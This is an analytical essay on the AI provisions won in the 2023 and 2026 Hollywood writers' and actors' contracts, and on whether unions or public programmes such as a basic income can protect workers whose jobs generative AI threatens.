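Koblin and Barnes reported in *Hollywood writers approve of strike as shutdown looms* that the guild's leaders had also been calling the moment "existential" in April, but they meant stagnant pay. Press interest soon shifted to AI. On 5 May, Fortune ran the same Associated Press story under two headlines that described AI's role in the strike differently. One called AI "one of the main reasons" for the strike, while the other was *ChatGPT is the ‘terrifying’ subtext of the writers’ strike* (Coyle, 2023).

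John Lopez, a screenwriter, had helped with the guild's working group on AI. In *Reflections on the WGA Strike, AI and Where We Go from Here*, he recalls fearing that negotiators would drop the subject as "bigger issues took center stage". He stopped worrying about whether members understood when a young comedy writer walked past him on the picket line outside Disney with a sign that read "ChatGPT doesn't have Childhood Trauma".

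News outlets' interest in AI grew as the strike went on. AI had until recently been "practically a non-issue" in Hollywood's labour talks, according to KCRW's *Screenwriter Billy Ray*, but by September Rogin and Corkery of PBS were describing it as central to the negotiations. The Hustle reported that it was one of the last points resolved in the writers' deal. That doesn't necessarily make it the biggest issue, because new subjects take time to negotiate when neither side has old contract language to start from.

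If the studios had accepted the guild's AI terms in May, the two sides would still have been $343 million a year apart on the guild's own figures, and a strike would have been very likely. It is much less clear that 11,500 people would have gone without work for five months if the studios had met the pay demands but refused to discuss AI. Data & Society's *Getting Beyond the AI Existential Crisis* (2024) is about right in describing AI as "front and center" but streaming as the "larger looming concern".

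The same goes for the actors, although the threat of replicas made AI more immediate for them. Maria Prudente, an actor who belonged to the theatre union, wrote in *Actors are striking because we’ve long been in crisis* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) that the dispute was "not at its heart about new technology or AI". In 2014, well before companies could animate actors' faces, one paid Prudente $100 for a commercial and the right to use her likeness online and elsewhere.

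Fran Drescher, the president of SAG-AFTRA, linked the issues in a speech on 13 July, which the UCF College of Business replayed on a podcast. She said that "streaming, digital, AI" had changed the whole business model and that the contract had to change with it. Streaming had already cut people's pay, and they expected AI to do the same. Kolhatkar's ranking of residuals as urgent and AI as existential therefore holds up well. However, she wrote too little about AI, which is the opposite of the complaint about most of the press coverage.

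### Techdirt's objection

In *The Writers’ Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not*, published on the technology blog Techdirt, Ross Pruden supports the strike and thinks the studios could afford better pay. But he opposes the writers' AI demands, comparing restrictions on AI to banning aeroplanes because people enjoy road trips.

Pruden has done the work himself. Before writing a script, a screenwriter prepares a plot, a list of characters, a long synopsis and a sequence of story beats, which can take two to twelve weeks. He says it took three minutes with ChatGPT. He recalls the British print workers who lost their 1986 strike against the computers that made their typesetting machines obsolete. He thinks writers should lose their jobs to AI "if their job can be done better by AI."

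Kolhatkar overstates the Writers Guild's demands by saying that it wouldn't let writers use AI. The Markup (2023) reported that the guild wasn't trying to ban AI completely.

A striking writer told the Tech Workers Coalition (2023) that the worry was executives getting rid of most writers and turning the rest into "AI custodians", paid as little as possible to rewrite what the software produced. The writer wasn't worried about an all-AI writers' room in the next year. Adam Conover, one of the guild's negotiators, thought AI "completely overhyped" but expected the studios to try to cut writers this way anyway.

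Adam Johnson, the media critic who had noticed the writers' divisions, went further in The Column's *As TV Writers Strike, US Media Uncritically Echoes Film Studio Execs*, arguing that AI would save no labour because fixing a bad script takes longer than writing a good one. He added that studio bosses had every reason to exaggerate what AI could do, to make writers feel replaceable. Cory Doctorow similarly argued in Pluralistic's *How the Writers Guild sunk AI’s ship* that workers who say AI will take their jobs are advertising it to their employers. Such scepticism was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but it is a poor defence against the much stronger systems of 2026. Johnson did at least see why the guild wanted protection anyway, as a hedge against what the software might do in five or ten years.

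One reply rests on how writers are paid, however good the software is. Pruden describes someone developing an idea alone, unpaid, in the hope of selling it. That person only benefits from saving ten weeks, whereas a television staff writer on a weekly wage loses ten weeks' pay. A Techdirt reader made much the same point under the article, predicting that studios would hire writers for two weeks to think up prompts and then let them go.

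Pruden comes close to agreeing in the comments, where he suggests making writers partners by giving them a percentage of every film they work on. With a large enough share, staff writers could also gain from the time saved. Kolhatkar had set the same condition in June, when she welcomed AI that frees up people's time as long as they earn as much as before.

He still thinks the writers will lose "sooner or later". If he is right, the writers had a reason to bargain over AI in 2023, while the studios still needed them to make shows.

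## Whether contracts and public programmes can protect workers

Kolhatkar supported two remedies in 2023 but never connected them. In her strike coverage, she backs collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates for everyone it represents. Her column on AI doesn't mention unions, but in the ZNetwork copy she lists five ways for the government to help people directly: a renewed child tax credit, tax-funded Medicare for All in place of private health insurance, larger Social Security payments, reparations for Black Americans and a guaranteed basic income.

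Kolhatkar asks for very few labour protections. In her AI column, she names no law or contract that would protect people's pay when software saves them time. In Socialist Project's *Hollywood Executives Bring Industry to Halt Rather Than Pay Workers* (2023), she backs the strikers on pay and residuals without endorsing any figure, and hopes for "a ripple effect" among other workers. She proposes no rule for AI in her YES! Magazine essay. Her most specific demand, shorter hours without loss of pay, was for car workers. She does not call for limits on layoffs, consent to AI training or a tax on automation in any of these pieces. The unions themselves came up with the AI rules that Hollywood eventually adopted.

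### Revising an AI draft

*What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reprints Article 72 of the writers' 2023 contract, which contains their rules on AI. The rules start from what the studios had already conceded in May, that software is not a person, so it can't be a writer, and its output is not literary material.

Suppose a studio uses AI to generate a screenplay and tells a writer to revise it. The contract published by the WGA (2023) includes a nearly identical example. The studio must tell the writer that AI produced the draft. It must also pay the writer as if the draft did not exist, which means at least the minimum for a full screenplay plus an extra sum due when a writer starts from nothing. The draft can't reduce the writer's credit or take away their "separated rights", which let the author of an original script earn more from uses such as sequels.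 If the studio later hires a second writer, it can pay that person the lower rewrite rate, because by then a human has written the script.

Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024) put minimum pay for an original screenplay on a high-budget film at just over $160,000, and for a rewrite at just over a quarter of that. On those figures, the rule is worth roughly $120,000 to the first writer, and generating a draft with AI doesn't reduce the minimum the studio must pay that writer.

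But the rule protects only the writers a studio hires, and doesn't require it to hire any. A studio could generate fifty drafts and commission one writer where it once would have tried out several. Article 72 doesn't forbid a studio to generate a script. When the guild tells members in its summary that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", it is giving a definition, not describing a ban. Copyright may be the stronger deterrent, because a studio would struggle to own a script that no human had written.

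The pay and credit rules have another gap because they cover only AI text that nobody has yet published or exploited. The studios promised not to publish AI writing to get around these rules, but if an outsider self-published an AI-made novel and a studio bought the film rights, the screenwriter might well be paid for an adaptation rather than an original script.

A studio can't require a writer to use ChatGPT, but a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent, so Brookings was only half right that writers now decide whether and how to use AI. Nothing stops an executive from favouring writers whose speed suggests they use AI. According to the WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, the disclosure rule also covers AI-generated notes on a script, though a writer can't easily tell whether AI wrote the notes.

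The guild and the studios did not settle whether members' scripts can be used to train AI. The guild reserved the right to argue that this use breaks the contract or the law, and the studios did not concede either claim.

### Paying for a copy of an actor

The actors' contract came in November. According to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), a producer who wants to make a digital replica with an actor's participation must give 48 hours' notice and get the actor's signed consent. To use the replica in new scenes, the producer generally needs consent to a "reasonably specific description" of the use. Extras have similar rights and get a day's pay if they come in only for a scan.

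Payment for using a replica depends on how many days the actor would have worked, which the producer estimates in good faith. If an actor earns $1,500 a day and the replica's scenes would have taken four days to film, the producer owes $6,000. The producer owes nothing extra if the actor also performed in the scene, or if the actor's existing salary would have covered the work. Using the replica in a different film requires separate consent and negotiation.

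These rules remove much of what a producer would save by copying an actor, but the consent requirement gives less protection to actors with little bargaining power. A producer can ask for consent in the employment contract, when an unknown actor may fear losing the part by refusing.

The 2023 rules on synthetic performers were much weaker. A producer who used one in place of a human actor had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". Bargaining in good faith doesn't require an agreement, so a producer could negotiate and still pay nothing. If the producer skipped the notice, the union could win money but couldn't have the character removed from the film. The actors also got regular meetings about what payment, "if any", they should receive for AI training.

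### What happened next

By 2025 the writers' guild had met every major studio to discuss AI. It had seen no evidence that they were generating scripts or assigning writers to work on AI material, according to *Written By*, the magazine of its western branch. The rules may have worked, since a studio that must pay full price for a revision has little reason to generate the draft. But studios may also have avoided AI because it still wrote poor scripts then, and the guild could have missed violations because it relies heavily on studios to disclose what they do. WGA's *Know Your Rights* (2026), updated in November, describes court filings and lobbying but no case of a studio breaking the rules.

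In its summary of the 2026 contract, the WGA says that an "industry contraction" had reduced the number of jobs and strained the fund that pays for writers' health insurance. It doesn't blame AI for the contraction. Still, a rule about what writers earn for revising AI drafts only helps writers who have been hired.

Health insurance therefore dominated the writers' 2026 talks. The guild won $280 million in new company contributions and, as WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains, accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one in return. The contract keeps all the 2023 AI rules and adds a requirement that companies notify the guild when they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the deal, including any payment to writers. According to people familiar with the talks cited in TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative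 Agreement With AMPTP*, the studios didn't want to set a payment in this round.

The new contract lasts until May 2030. AI improved enormously during the last one, so four years is a long time to wait to bargain over it again.

### The "Tilly tax"

After Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", became notorious in Hollywood in 2025, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wanted a fee that would make such characters cost as much as real actors. *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026) quotes Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator: "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans."

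Under the expected version described in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, a producer who used a synthetic performer in a role that would have paid a union actor $50,000 would pay that amount into a compensation fund. The producer would save nothing on wages, but the actor would still lose the work.

The studios refused. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them. The studios had given much the same reason for not bargaining over AI in 2023.

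The union got a test for the use of synthetic performers instead of a tax. Producers agreed that they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). That value is measured partly against what a digital replica of a real actor could do, and a replica requires that actor's consent and usually payment. Producers must also notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule. If they break these commitments, an arbitrator can award damages greater than the actor's lost pay.

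The tax would have set a price for the $50,000 role in advance, whereas under the test the price could be anything from zero to well over $50,000. Crabtree-Ireland argues that this uncertainty is a deterrent, and he expects each case to take about a month, which is awkward for a production with a stage booked. That seems right while synthetic performers are a novelty. But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so much depends on the first few arbitrators, and studios have more room to argue than they would have had under a tax. A studio might argue, for instance, that a synthetic cast let it shoot a film it couldn't otherwise have afforded.

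In AFP's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026), Crabtree-Ireland conceded that the terms fall short of "a complete prohibition". Some smaller gains are firmer. For films that start shooting from July 2027, producers will need an actor's consent to dub them into another language with a replica. Producers also can't use replicas during a strike to do work that the actors could refuse. This may prove the most valuable rule, because a strike does little harm to a studio that can keep filming without its actors.

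TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reported that 91% of voters approved the contract, but only 19% of eligible members returned ballots. World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) calls both unions' deals "a coordinated betrayal by union bureaucracies". The low turnout does not show strong support, but "betrayal" is hard to reconcile with contracts that kept the 2023 protections and added to them without costing anyone months of pay.

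### Can other workers copy Hollywood?

Brookings said the writers' victory "matters for all workers". Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology, told Fortune (2023) that he hoped it would be a model for other content industries. Crabtree-Ireland calls collective bargaining the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI. His claim is plausible, since the writers had enforceable rules within a year of ChatGPT's release.

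Most people in jobs exposed to generative AI have no union to bargain for them. Brookings forecast that the technology could save writers and authors at least half the time on all their tasks, and lawyers at least half on more than 80% of their core tasks. Screenwriters are unusual among these workers in having a powerful union. Only about 6% of American private-sector employees belonged to a union in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the share was lower still in finance and professional services. The actor and writer Alex Manugian told Kolhatkar on the picket line that America had become "less and less of a union country". She quotes him but doesn't discuss what this decline means for the ripple effect she hopes for.

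Forming a union wouldn't be enough either. The AMPTP bargains for more than 350 producers at once, but a contract at one advertising agency would leave its rivals free to undercut it. Under American law, workers can't force competing employers to bargain as a group. Many copywriters and illustrators are also freelancers. Labour law generally doesn't protect freelancers when they organise, and they can break competition law by agreeing on prices.

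Similar rules could still protect other workers. Translation agencies, for example, often pay less for correcting a machine's output than for translating from scratch, a practice Article 72 prevents in Hollywood. A legislature could require clients to disclose AI drafts, or set a minimum rate for revising them, without translators having to strike. Besides negotiating contracts, SAG-AFTRA wants Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness.

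### What the public programmes would do

Kolhatkar's public programmes have a great advantage over a contract because they would reach people without a union, but her evidence for them is weaker. She says the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which provides nonpartisan analysis to Congress, found that wealth inequality grew significantly between 1979 and 2019. But the passages she quotes are about income (what a household receives in a year), not wealth (what it owns). They match the subject of the CBO's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2019* (2022).

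One passage attributes much of the rise in inequality to "market income" at the top, meaning wages, profits and investment returns before taxes and benefits. Kolhatkar takes this to mean that the rich "hoarded more wealth", which doesn't follow, since people can spend a high income as well as save it. The finding better supports her other remedy, stronger unions, which might have limited inequality at its source if it grew largely before taxes and benefits.

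The other passage says that "transfers" reduced inequality as they grew for the poorest fifth of households. In the CBO's household income reports, that word means help for people on low incomes, such as Medicaid and food assistance. The CBO counts Social Security and Medicare separately, as social insurance, and treats the child tax credit as part of the tax system. The passage is therefore not evidence for expanding any of those three programmes, though it supports Kolhatkar's simpler point that benefits raise recipients' incomes.

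Her list is also poorly suited to job losses. If one of the agency's copywriters, aged 35 and without children, lost a $60,000 job to AI, the child tax credit would pay nothing and higher Social Security benefits would be decades away. Reparations are meant to redress a different injustice. Medicare for All would keep the copywriter insured, and a basic income would provide some cash. Kolhatkar doesn't mention unemployment insurance, the existing programme designed for this situation.

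She also does not say how large a basic income should be. At $1,000 a month, it would replace a fifth of the copywriter's salary, and paying it to every American adult would cost more than $3 trillion a year before any offsetting taxes or spending cuts.

A deeper objection to payments is that they leave employers in control. In the AI column, Kolhatkar asks why people "lack so much control over our destinies". A monthly cheque gives the copywriter no say in what software the agency buys or whom it dismisses. The Hollywood contracts have gaps, but they let writers refuse to use ChatGPT and actors refuse to be digitally copied.

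The best reply is that people who can pay their bills can more easily refuse an employer's terms. The studio executive quoted in Deadline wanted the writers' strike to last until people lost their homes. A basic income of $1,000 a month would have given each striker nearly $5,000 over the 148 days. That wouldn't have covered the rent on most Los Angeles apartments, but it would have made the threat less frightening.

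Public health insurance might have helped more. Screenwriters must earn a minimum to qualify for the Writers Guild of America's health plan, and the guild says that minimum will rise to $53,773 in July 2027. If the government had insured them, the guild could have used its bargaining power in 2026 on something else, such as payment for AI training, and wouldn't have needed to accept a fourth year on its contract to rescue its health fund.

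Experimental evidence for the reply is mixed. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues studied 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group, so the money gave them some freedom, but they did not end up in better jobs. The experiment did not test what would happen if everyone in a workplace received the money and bargained together, as they would in a strike.

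If software could do the copywriter's whole job, the money would matter far more as income than as bargaining power, and the people receiving it would depend on voters to continue the payments.
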